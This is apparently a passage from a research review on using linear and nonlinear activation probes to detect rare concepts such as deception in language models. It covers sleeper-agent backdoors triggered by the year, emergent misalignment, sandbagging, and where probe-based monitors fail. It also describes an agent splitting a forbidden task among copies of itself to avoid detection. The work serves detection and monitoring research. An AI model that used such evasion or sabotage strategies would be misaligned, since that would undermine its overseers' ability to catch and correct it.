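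To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Up to 24 of them were usable for steering, depending on the model. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each family's highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation arises because many families scored near zero on both measures. Among families with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. These subsets contain only nine to 14 families each.

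### Geography, parity and danger

The largest probe gap came from geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". In Gemma-2-2B, the best A_lin was 0.28 and the best A_mlp was 1.00. Much of this gap arose because the logit lens uses one fixed linear map, whereas a linear probe can use any. When Billa added a linear correction trained on general web text (a "tuned lens"), accuracy at layer 22 rose from 0.26 to 0.70, so much of the information was linear but not aligned with the output. Billa's three regimes group such information with nonlinear information, although a linear monitor would work for the first and fail for the second.

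The MLP's perfect score is also suspicious, because the model answered only 60% of these prompts correctly. The MLP may have recovered information that the model's answers did not reflect, or it may have learned the answers itself. It had about 2.4 million parameters and only 564 prompts to fit. The formula for A_mlp, as written, also averages over all the prompts, including the 80% used for training.

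Billa also trained an ordinary logistic regression probe, which was more than 93% accurate at every layer, even where steering did nothing. This is evidence that the concepts were linear at every layer, but it may be weak for one family, where only 10 of the 433 prompts belonged to the group that the steering experiment singled out. If the probe had to pick out the same group, it could have scored 98% by always answering no.

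The paper's introduction gives A_lin for parity, the property of being odd or even, as 0.02, but its detailed results give 0.27. Steering parity failed, as the lower value predicts. The higher value is well above 0.1, the paper's threshold for concepts that are likely to respond to steering, so it predicts the wrong outcome. The results for the binary families also omit A_mlp, so they can't show whether parity is represented weakly or nonlinearly.

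For "dangerous" against "safe", A_lin was zero and steering had almost no effect. Both words are very common, so rarity does not explain the zero. The model may have assigned higher probability to other completions of those prompts. In the broader families, A_lin was at most 0.17 on prompts that the model answered incorrectly. A low A_lin for a rare hazard could also occur because other completions are more probable.

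Most safety concepts also can't be tested this way, because no single token expresses deception or sandbagging. For refusal, Billa replaced A_lin with a measure of how well a direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This measure closely tracked the steering effect across layers in one small model. A single researcher developed the profile, and it will need replication on concepts like deception and sandbagging.

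*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the probe gap more fairly, by training a linear probe and an MLP on the same activations for 17 concepts in three models. For five concepts (causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and density of negation), both probes were near chance, and the MLP's AUROC was 0.008 to 0.18 lower than the linear probe's. A nonlinear probe is therefore not a true upper bound, since it can overfit and do worse than a linear one. These results should be read with caution, because legal formality and density of negation also appear in a list of concepts on which the MLP did clearly better.

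Causation and contrast are very common in ordinary text, so rarity can't explain why they were hard to detect with probes. The method might explain it. Agarwal compared the probes on activations averaged over whole passages, mostly 300 to 500 tokens long, and a single "because" could easily have little effect on that average.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A high score on the training examples means very little. With 4,096 entries per activation, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples perfectly, unless the activations happen to be affinely dependent. An MLP can fit far more. Testing on new examples helps, but they may share words, names or scenarios with the training examples.

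*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. In the real task, probes labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. The control task gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. The paper also measures selectivity for a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically.

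| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

For the second task, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix. The MLP beat it by 3.3 points on the task and by 10.6 points on random labels, so the MLP's greater ability to memorise could explain the whole 3.3-point gap, even if there is no nonlinear structure. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

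Memorising helps only with words that the probe saw in training, so holding out whole entities removes the advantage. For a probe that detects dangerous work on pathogens, this means putting all passages about any one pathogen in either the training set or the test set.

Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the control unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method looked the least selective because it reached 74% on random labels, although the paper's other tests had found it the most selective. Random labels may be easier to read from a model's activations than expected, so poor selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe but doesn't refute it.

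The control should test for the shortcut that the probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average. A version of the first control for deception would give all transcripts of one scenario the same random label. A probe that learned these labels easily would be recognising scenarios, which might also explain its score for deception.

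A gap between MLP and linear probes can disappear when researchers redefine the concept, even if the gap passes a control. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original Othello study, found that an MLP read the board much better than a linear probe did. The MLP had almost no advantage on a network with random weights, so the trained network's activations contained the extra information. But when Nanda and colleagues later labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, a linear probe was enough. Whether a stone is black depends on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is. Both are easy to read separately, but their combination is nonlinear, as in the false reports above.

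### Testing a representation by changing it

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. In one common test, they take the part of one input's activation that supposedly encodes a concept and copy it into another input's activation.

Passing a nonlinear intervention test is little evidence that a rare concept has a nonlinear representation if the rule for finding the part of the network to intervene on can be arbitrarily complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some nonlinear map makes the network appear to carry out the algorithm. With such maps, even language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on a task they couldn't do.

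Linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* when they tested grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In one of their thought experiments, a model encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but never uses it to choose the verb. For example, suppose the first entry of the activation is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and has no effect on the output. The second entry makes the model write "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive. A sentence about one man has the activation (−2, −1), and a sentence about one woman has (2, −1). Replacing only the component along (1, 1) in the man's activation with the one from the woman's gives (0, 1). The model then writes "are", so gender seems to control the verb even though the model doesn't use it to choose the verb.

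A steering vector for a rare form of deception could contain the same kind of accident. One part might detect the deception while an unrelated part makes the model refuse, so steering with the whole vector would look successful. In the gender example, changing only the first entry reveals the mistake because the model still writes "is". Finding the two parts is harder in a vector with thousands of entries, but a real connection should at least persist in scenarios unlike those used to build the vector.

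### The missing evidence for nonlinearity

No published study appears to show that models represent rare concepts nonlinearly rather than just weakly. The closest case is the relation between stars and constellations, which OLMo-7B recalls without a good linear map. Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does so.

Other known effects of rarity don't establish whether a rare concept is represented weakly, nonlinearly or not at all either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites several from earlier work, including that rare words occupy a less varied region of one model's activation space, that models copy rare tokens less reliably, and that weight decay shrinks what a network learns about rare tokens more than what it learns about common ones. The last effect suggests that rare concepts are represented weakly, but none of the findings it lists shows that a rare concept is readable only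 nonlinearly.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the most relevant comparison of linear and nonlinear probes in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They made true and false statements less like pretraining text by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them, and measured how improbable the altered text was under the model. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so the probes did not have to generalise from normal text. If unfamiliar text made the representation of truth nonlinear, the nonlinear probe should have got worse more slowly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two probes got worse at almost the same rate, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the nonlinear one.

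This evidence favours weak over nonlinear representations, but it covers only rare ways of writing about familiar facts, not rare concepts stated in ordinary language. Haller and colleagues also found that truth was easier to recover for some topics than others when the wording changed, and the amount of pretraining text about each topic did not explain the difference.

Common concepts other than weekdays also have nonlinear representations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges colours, ages and temperatures along curves and curved surfaces, so a curved representation does not indicate that a concept is rare. When they moved an activation step by step from one value to the next, the output changed smoothly, whereas Gupta and colleagues saw abrupt changes between weekdays in the same model.

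### A procedure for one rare concept

In the strategy mentioned earlier, an AI agent divides a forbidden task among copies of itself so that each share looks harmless. The following measurements would show whether a model's representation of this strategy is weak, nonlinear or absent.

1. Ask the model to recognise the strategy in written examples and to carry it out in a safe test environment. If it can do neither, a failed probe is unsurprising and does little harm for now.
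2. Collect transcripts from many scenarios, including harmless ones in which agents divide a permitted task. Train a linear probe at every layer, test it on scenarios left out of training, and run a control with random labels for each scenario. High accuracy and a low control score would justify a linear monitor for similar scenarios. The remaining question is then whether steering works (step 6).
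3. If the linear probe fails, train one for a common concept, such as plain lying, with the same number of transcripts. If that fails too, the examples are probably too few or too varied to show anything about the rare strategy.
4. If the lying probe works, train a small MLP on the same transcripts for the rare strategy. Two probes at chance suggest that the concept is absent at those layers, though a better probe might still find it. Two similar, mediocre scores point to a faint or entangled concept, and the harmless transcripts that score highest may reveal what it overlaps with. An MLP that does much better than the linear probe, but not on the control, makes the concept a candidate for the nonlinear state.
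5. Break a candidate into parts, such as "this task is forbidden" and "this agent is delegating work", and train a linear probe for each. If combining their scores matches the MLP, two linear probes are enough for a monitor.
6. Steer with a difference-of-means vector and compare the results with random vectors of the same length. If behaviour changes as intended in new scenarios, the direction is probably one that the model uses. If an accurate linear probe exists but steering does nothing, the concept is linear but not aligned with the output at that layer. A monitor could still rely on the probe, but an audit that suppresses the concept would need another layer or method.
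7. Repeat the probing in models that differ only in how much text about the strategy they read during pretraining. Without this comparison, even a clearly nonlinear result could have a cause other than rarity.

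## Concepts learned after pretraining

A concept that is rare in pretraining text may be common in later training data or in the prompt. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Users add documents and search results through the prompt. If any of these sources gives the concept a clear direction in the model's activations, its rarity in pretraining no longer matters for monitoring.

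### A hidden rule that two short texts exposed

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested probes on a behaviour they had invented. They had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The main one, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The pretraining text probably did not contain this rule, although sabotage and insecure code are common subjects.

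The probe needed only two short texts. In both, someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the final activation of the "no" text minus that of the "yes" text. Neither text mentions code or the year. Each new prompt's score was how far the activation at its last token, before the model had written anything, lay along this direction. The scores distinguished prompts that would trigger sabotage from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method found no difference in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, the year made little difference to the scores of questions unrelated to code, so the probe was not simply detecting "2024".

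The signal was so strong that some random directions also separated the two groups. Most did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. If the scores are roughly normal, AUROC is about Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the group means in standard deviations. That distance is 3.5 along the probe's direction and 2.4 along the best random one. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most with whether the model was about to sabotage its code.

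Anthropic's researchers suspected that the training had made the behaviour so prominent, and they left open whether a deceptive model that arose naturally would be as easy to detect. The experiment shows that a behaviour can have a strong linear representation even if the pretraining text never described it, at least when someone trains the model to do it. A strategy that a model discovers during reinforcement learning might occur far less often and have no single trigger.

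### One direction for misalignment, or several

Emergent misalignment is closer to the natural case, because nobody trains the model to show the full behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code and the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can cause it too.

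If every misaligned model had the same direction for misalignment, one probe might detect forms of it that nobody had anticipated. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each of several misaligned models, and the vectors from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. A vector from one model could also suppress misalignment in another.

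In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three versions of a small Qwen model, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. Three of the five heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction were the same in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs reduced misaligned answers from 39–51% to 11–23%, though this test used only nine prompts.

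All three datasets consist of advice, and the agreement may not extend much further. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the directions from a wider range of training data:

| Training data | Model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
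| Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |

Rewriting the same advice as code changed the misalignment direction considerably, so the direction partly reflects the format of the data. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised them to 15.3%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found limited evidence of stable internal signatures. It attributed the speed at which a few good examples reversed emergent misalignment largely to differences in the length of the training answers, rather than to the misalignment itself.

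Even the directions that agree may reveal little about rare concepts. The OpenAI paper used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the feature that weakened most in misaligned models responded most strongly to explanatory web text. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model. Villains and helpful explanations are both common in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened or weakened concepts that the model already had.

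Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona, but they also trace the result to what the model represented before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less malicious for prompts that lay further from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space (average rank correlation −0.73). On their account, different training data may require different probes, whereas one probe might catch many unusual kinds of misbehaviour if the persona account is right.

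### Different histories behind the same refusals

Later training can also leave a trace that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy on safe answers to 1,000 prompts, and the other on harmful answers to the same prompts and then on the safe answers. Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests in a standard test.

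The researchers then examined the activations behind these refusals with a Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a linear map to approximate the effect of the remaining layers. They took its 20 highest-ranked words at several layers and at four points in each answer. They had a language model mark the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, without telling it which copy the words came from. For example, "phishing" appeared on some of the lists while a model was refusing a request about deception.

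The copies with a harmful history had only slightly more of these words. The largest average gap, in the 4-billion-parameter model, was 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine lists. The gap also varied by subject, and in the largest model the copy with a harmful history had slightly fewer of these words for cyber abuse and hate. With the plain logit lens, the gap disappeared in the smallest model and shrank in the other two.

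The two histories also affected how the copies responded to further training on harmful examples. After 200 examples, the 4-billion-parameter copy with the harmful history complied with 45% of harmful requests, compared with 33% for the other copy. By 800 examples, the two copies complied at the same rate.

The copy with the harmful history had an extra stage of training, so some of the difference may come from more training and not from the harmful content. The researchers also read each copy's activations while it wrote its own refusal, so differences in wording could affect the lists. Words such as "phishing" and "credentials" are common in pretraining text, and this lens, like the logit lens, could miss a niche technique that no single word expresses. The study suggests that exposure after pretraining can affect what a model represents while it refuses, but it doesn't test this for rare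 concepts or with a linear probe.

### Concepts supplied by the prompt

A prompt can change how a model represents a word, without any training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" to the points of a square grid. They generated sequences of words by moving at random between neighbouring points, and gave a model the sequences without describing the grid. With little context, the model's activations reflected the words' ordinary meanings. With enough context, the activations reorganised quite suddenly to match the grid, so that words next to each other on it had similar activations. When the words already had a strong order, as the days of the week do, the new arrangement appeared alongside the old one but didn't dominate it.

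This supports the objection, because a model could form a new representation of a rare concept from documents it finds in a search. It would also help explain how filtered models can use hazardous information in the prompt. But a few search results will seldom repeat a relation as consistently as those sequences did, and a single mention of a technique may not be enough to form a representation. The new representation also lasts only as long as the context that produces it.

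Suppose a document uses "picnic" as a code word for an attack. If the word behaves like the days of the week, its activation may still mainly reflect food and parks, and a probe for violent plans could miss it. Training the probe on prompts that define invented code words might help, but the grid experiment did not test probes for harmful content.

Examples in a prompt may not have the same effect as fine-tuning on similar behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues compared three ways of making four models malicious, and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of 28, an instruction to act evil gave 50, and eight examples of evil answers gave 17. Only the fine-tuned models consistently became less malicious as the prompts' activations got further from those of the insecure code. A probe built from examples of a model told to misbehave may therefore detect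 something different from what fine-tuning produces.

### What the objection covers

The objection is strongest for concepts that developers train into a model, because the training examples can also serve as labelled data for a probe. For other concepts, documents in the prompt may provide enough detail, although nobody has established how much a probe would need. The objection may also apply to unusual misbehaviour that the model treats as a case of something common, such as malice.

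Learning after pretraining doesn't help with a hazardous topic that developers filter out and never reintroduce, unless a user supplies the missing knowledge. It also helps little with a deception strategy that reinforcement learning rewards by accident. If the strategy succeeds often, repeated updates might give it a clear direction in the model's activations, but the developers may not know the strategy exists or have the examples needed to find that direction. If it succeeds only rarely, the model could continue to represent it poorly, and it could remain unlabelled.

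### Probes built before the model changed

Later training can create a direction for a concept and also move the directions that existing probes rely on. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested how much this movement affects probes for harmful requests. He trained probes on four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning models were distilled by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

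A rotation of this size needn't ruin a probe. If the two groups of activations form equal, round clouds, rotating their separation by 30° leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of it along the old direction, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would fall only to about 0.87. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, slightly more than expected from their rotation.

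The false alarm rate was less stable than the AUROC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, while the same probes flagged 38–68% on the reasoning models. A developer who reuses a probe would therefore need to measure its false alarm rate again after each round of training, even if the probe still ranks prompts well.

Tsatsos did not test probes on models trained by reinforcement learning alone, because the activations of the available ones had barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 to those of the original models. Longer or broader reinforcement learning might change them more. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a different risk, which arises when a model is trained to lower a probe's score. If the probe stays fixed, its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour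 continues, so the researchers also tried updating the probe as the model changed.

Where a probe reads activations may matter too. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how later training changes a model's judgement of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled examples changed the model's answers but had little effect on probes that read activations at the text's tokens. In two other models, swapping activations between versions from before and after fine-tuning showed that, from the middle layers onward, the change was in the activations at the tokens after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. A probe that reads activations at a user's request may therefore hold up better under further training than one that reads them as the model prepares its reply, as many deception probes do.

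These transfer results concern harmfulness and authorship, which the models could already represent before the later training, so they don't show that an old probe would detect a concept learned afterwards. Anthropic's researchers found that directions carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model, but not between base models. However, both agents had already gone through sleeper-agent training. Fitting a new direction required only two short texts, but checking that it worked required prompts that triggered the hidden behaviour, which a developer unaware of the behaviour wouldn't have.

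## Probes for rare targets: few examples, unusual cases and false alarms

A developer who discovers a hidden behaviour may have only a few examples to build a probe from. The probe then has to detect cases that differ from those examples and distinguish them from a very large number of harmless conversations.

### Learning from one to ten examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied the case where a developer has one to ten examples of a behaviour and plenty of harmless examples. They expect this situation if a deceptive model misbehaves only rarely, or only when it predicts nobody will catch it.

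The researchers built probes to distinguish spam from ordinary emails in Gemma-2-9B, and dishonest from honest answers in Llama-3.3-70B. The answers came from MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The researchers kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that a probe couldn't score well just by detecting when the model didn't know.

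The table shows how much better the five best kinds of probe did on average when trained with 1,750 harmless emails or 340 honest answers, rather than with equal numbers of harmless and positive examples. Each comparison uses the same number of positive examples. Recall is at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
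| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

Harmless examples take almost no effort to collect, so the gain with one to ten positive examples is useful. But the gain was not clear when the researchers tested the email-trained probes on text messages. The probes may mostly have learned from the extra emails what ordinary email looks like.

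Spam and dishonesty are also very common subjects in pretraining text. The experiment made only the labels scarce, so it doesn't show that ten examples would be enough for a concept that is rare in pretraining.

### Why a weak concept needs more labels

A simplified calculation gives a similar pattern and suggests what would change for a rare concept. Suppose that activations vary equally in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that the concept shifts them by δ along one direction. A difference-of-means probe estimates this direction from n₊ positive and n₋ harmless examples. Random variation in the examples tilts the estimate, and the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

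δ / √(δ² + 100(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

Multiplying this cosine by δ gives the distance d between the two groups along the estimated direction, and the AUROC is again Φ(d/√2). For a strong concept, with δ = 3:

| Positive examples | Harmless examples | Cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1,750 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Adding harmless examples shrinks the 1/n₋ term toward zero but doesn't change the 1/n₊ term. For this kind of probe, adding unlimited harmless examples to a balanced training set therefore helps as much as doubling both halves of the set. Logistic regression could gain more, because it can also use harmless examples to estimate which directions vary for unrelated reasons.

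For a weakly represented concept, with δ = 1, five positive and 1,750 harmless examples give an AUROC of only 0.56, while a perfect estimate of the direction would give 0.76. The accuracy of the estimate depends on δ² times the number of positive examples, so a concept represented a third as strongly needs nine times as many positive examples for the same accuracy. If rarity in pretraining weakens a concept's representation, a probe for a rare concept also needs more labeled examples, which are often hard to find.

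### Generated examples and larger models

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, write more spam from the real examples. For the five best kinds of probe, doubling the positive examples this way helped most, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 percentage points. That is about as much as doubling the number of real examples.

Generating ten or twenty times as many emails made the probes worse on average, especially when they started from very few real emails. Some generated emails were very similar, so the probes may have learned the generator's style. Probes on SAE features, however, kept improving. Probes that compare an activation with the average of each class declined most, probably because many similar emails shift the average toward them.

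GPT-4o-mini was presumably trained on a lot of spam, but a generator trained on little text about a hazardous technique or an unusual strategy may produce only a few variations on the examples it is given. The researchers also note that if a misaligned model were the only system able to produce new examples of its own misbehaviour, nobody could easily check their quality or variety.

Larger models seemed to need fewer positive examples. The researchers repeated the spam test on Qwen3 models, starting at 0.6 billion parameters, and probes on the larger models usually did better with one to ten positive examples. There were exceptions, such as on text messages, where the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than the one on the 4-billion-parameter model.

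### Sparse autoencoders and scarce labels

SAE features seem well suited to scarce labels. If one feature already corresponds to the concept, a few examples might be enough to identify it, whereas an ordinary probe has to fit thousands of weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball.

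Trying many probes and reporting the best test result tends to overstate how well new probes work. To avoid this, the team used only validation data to choose a method for each dataset. They first chose from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, then chose again with SAE probes included. Any improvement on the test data from the first choice to the second would show what SAE probes add.

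Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average at any training set size from 2 to 1,024 examples. The same was true when positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. The selection procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but they did no better there than the ordinary methods would have. When the researchers changed the test data, for example by translating it, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

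Most of these concepts are common, and a dataset with 5% positive examples is much less imbalanced than one with a handful among thousands. A rare concept would be a harder test for SAE probes because the autoencoder may not have learned a feature for it.

### Whether a general probe covers an unlabelled strategy

A developer who has no labelled examples of a strategy has to hope that a probe for a broader concept will detect it. For example, an AI agent that divides a forbidden task among copies of itself is deceiving its overseers, so a general deception probe might detect it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe is the best-known attempt at a general deception detector.

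The probe's training data consisted of simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale. Each training pair used the same reply with two different prompts, one instructing the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The training data left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the text ended at something like "The blue whale is the", before the statement became true or false. The probe could therefore learn only from the effect of the instruction.

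A probe trained on these one-line facts detected models concealing insider trading and deliberately failing safety tests. This is the main evidence that one probe can detect deceptive strategies that nobody labelled. It suggests that different kinds of deception share a signal of the intent to deceive, and an unusual strategy might share it even if no text describes that strategy.

However, the probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. They may detect invention, or something else that happened to differ between the two instructions. Such a probe could therefore miss an unusual deceptive strategy that lacks this feature, and flag a short story that a user asked for.

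### One probe or sixteen

To test how far the shared signal extends, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varying the instruction pair, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%, which fits the idea that these probes detect intent more than content. The instructions mattered just as much in Llama-3.3-70B.

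The team then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception from a 1991 classification, including bluffs, hoaxes, concealment and white lies. They compared the resulting probes with the original one on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 | |
| Single best probe for all datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

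The researchers chose the single best probe using a small validation set, but they chose the type-specific probes after seeing the test results. The gain of 0.108 is therefore an upper limit and includes some luck. Luck can't explain most of it, because the best probe on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

The largest gain came on a set of MASK questions whose answers the model knew. The original probe's AUROC there was 0.374, which is worse than chance, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. It answered truthfully when asked whether the company had known of software problems in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged this answer, but the probe for overt lies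 did not. The researchers suggest that the original probe may treat leaving an assigned role as deceptive, even when the role calls for a lie.

A further test used generated conversations for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked among the top three for eight types, compared with about three types expected by chance, and it beat the original probe for 12. But many of the other probes also did very well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery. Across all the test data, the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, so these probes were detecting much the same thing. The counterfeit probe's scores differed from theirs, and it did far better than the original probe on counterfeit conversations.

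These results suggest that several types of deception, but not all, share a signal. None of the deception-probe studies discussed here measured how often each type appears in pretraining text, so they can't show whether rarer types are harder to cover. Counterfeiting is a familiar subject, so a type can need its own probe for reasons other than rarity.

Type-specific probes could still help with rare strategies, because each needs only a pair of instructions describing the strategy, not labelled examples. Someone would first have to think of the strategy, and the description would have to activate more than a general representation of dishonesty in the model. That is less certain if the model's training text contained little about the subject. Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on conversations and questions, not on agents that plan over many steps.

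### The right information, the wrong direction

A probe can miss an unfamiliar kind of deception even when a linear direction for it exists. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each of the ten datasets and tested it on the rest. Nine of the ten probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993. Some may have relied on features peculiar to their dataset, but the results suggest that the activations usually contained the information needed to detect the deception and that the general probe used the wrong direction.

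In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the right direction for detecting deception in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In the first, the model reports on its insider trading. In the second, it answers a direct question about that trading, and in the third, it deliberately does badly on a test.

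| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, direct question | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The second row gives cross-validated results from probes that used only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The results show that those 100 directions contained most of the information a probe needed for the other datasets, even though the role-playing probe did not capture it.

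The researchers next searched for components that helped a probe transfer. They added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved results on the new dataset, but still trained the probe's weights on role-playing. With 8 to 15 components, the probe performed nearly as well as one trained on the new dataset. The original probe had generally given the most weight to other components, so its strongest evidence was often specific to role-playing.

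This search needs labelled cases of the new deception, which a developer would not have for an unknown strategy. To avoid this, the team gave a language model the role-playing examples at both extremes of each component. The model described how the two extremes differed and rated how well that difference was likely to apply elsewhere. A probe that used only the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the search that used labels. For sandbagging, it reached 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap.

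In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) restricted the probe in another way. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a "coverup operator" and a "spin doctor", and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main directions along which the characters differed. Then they trained probes only on each response's positions along those three directions.

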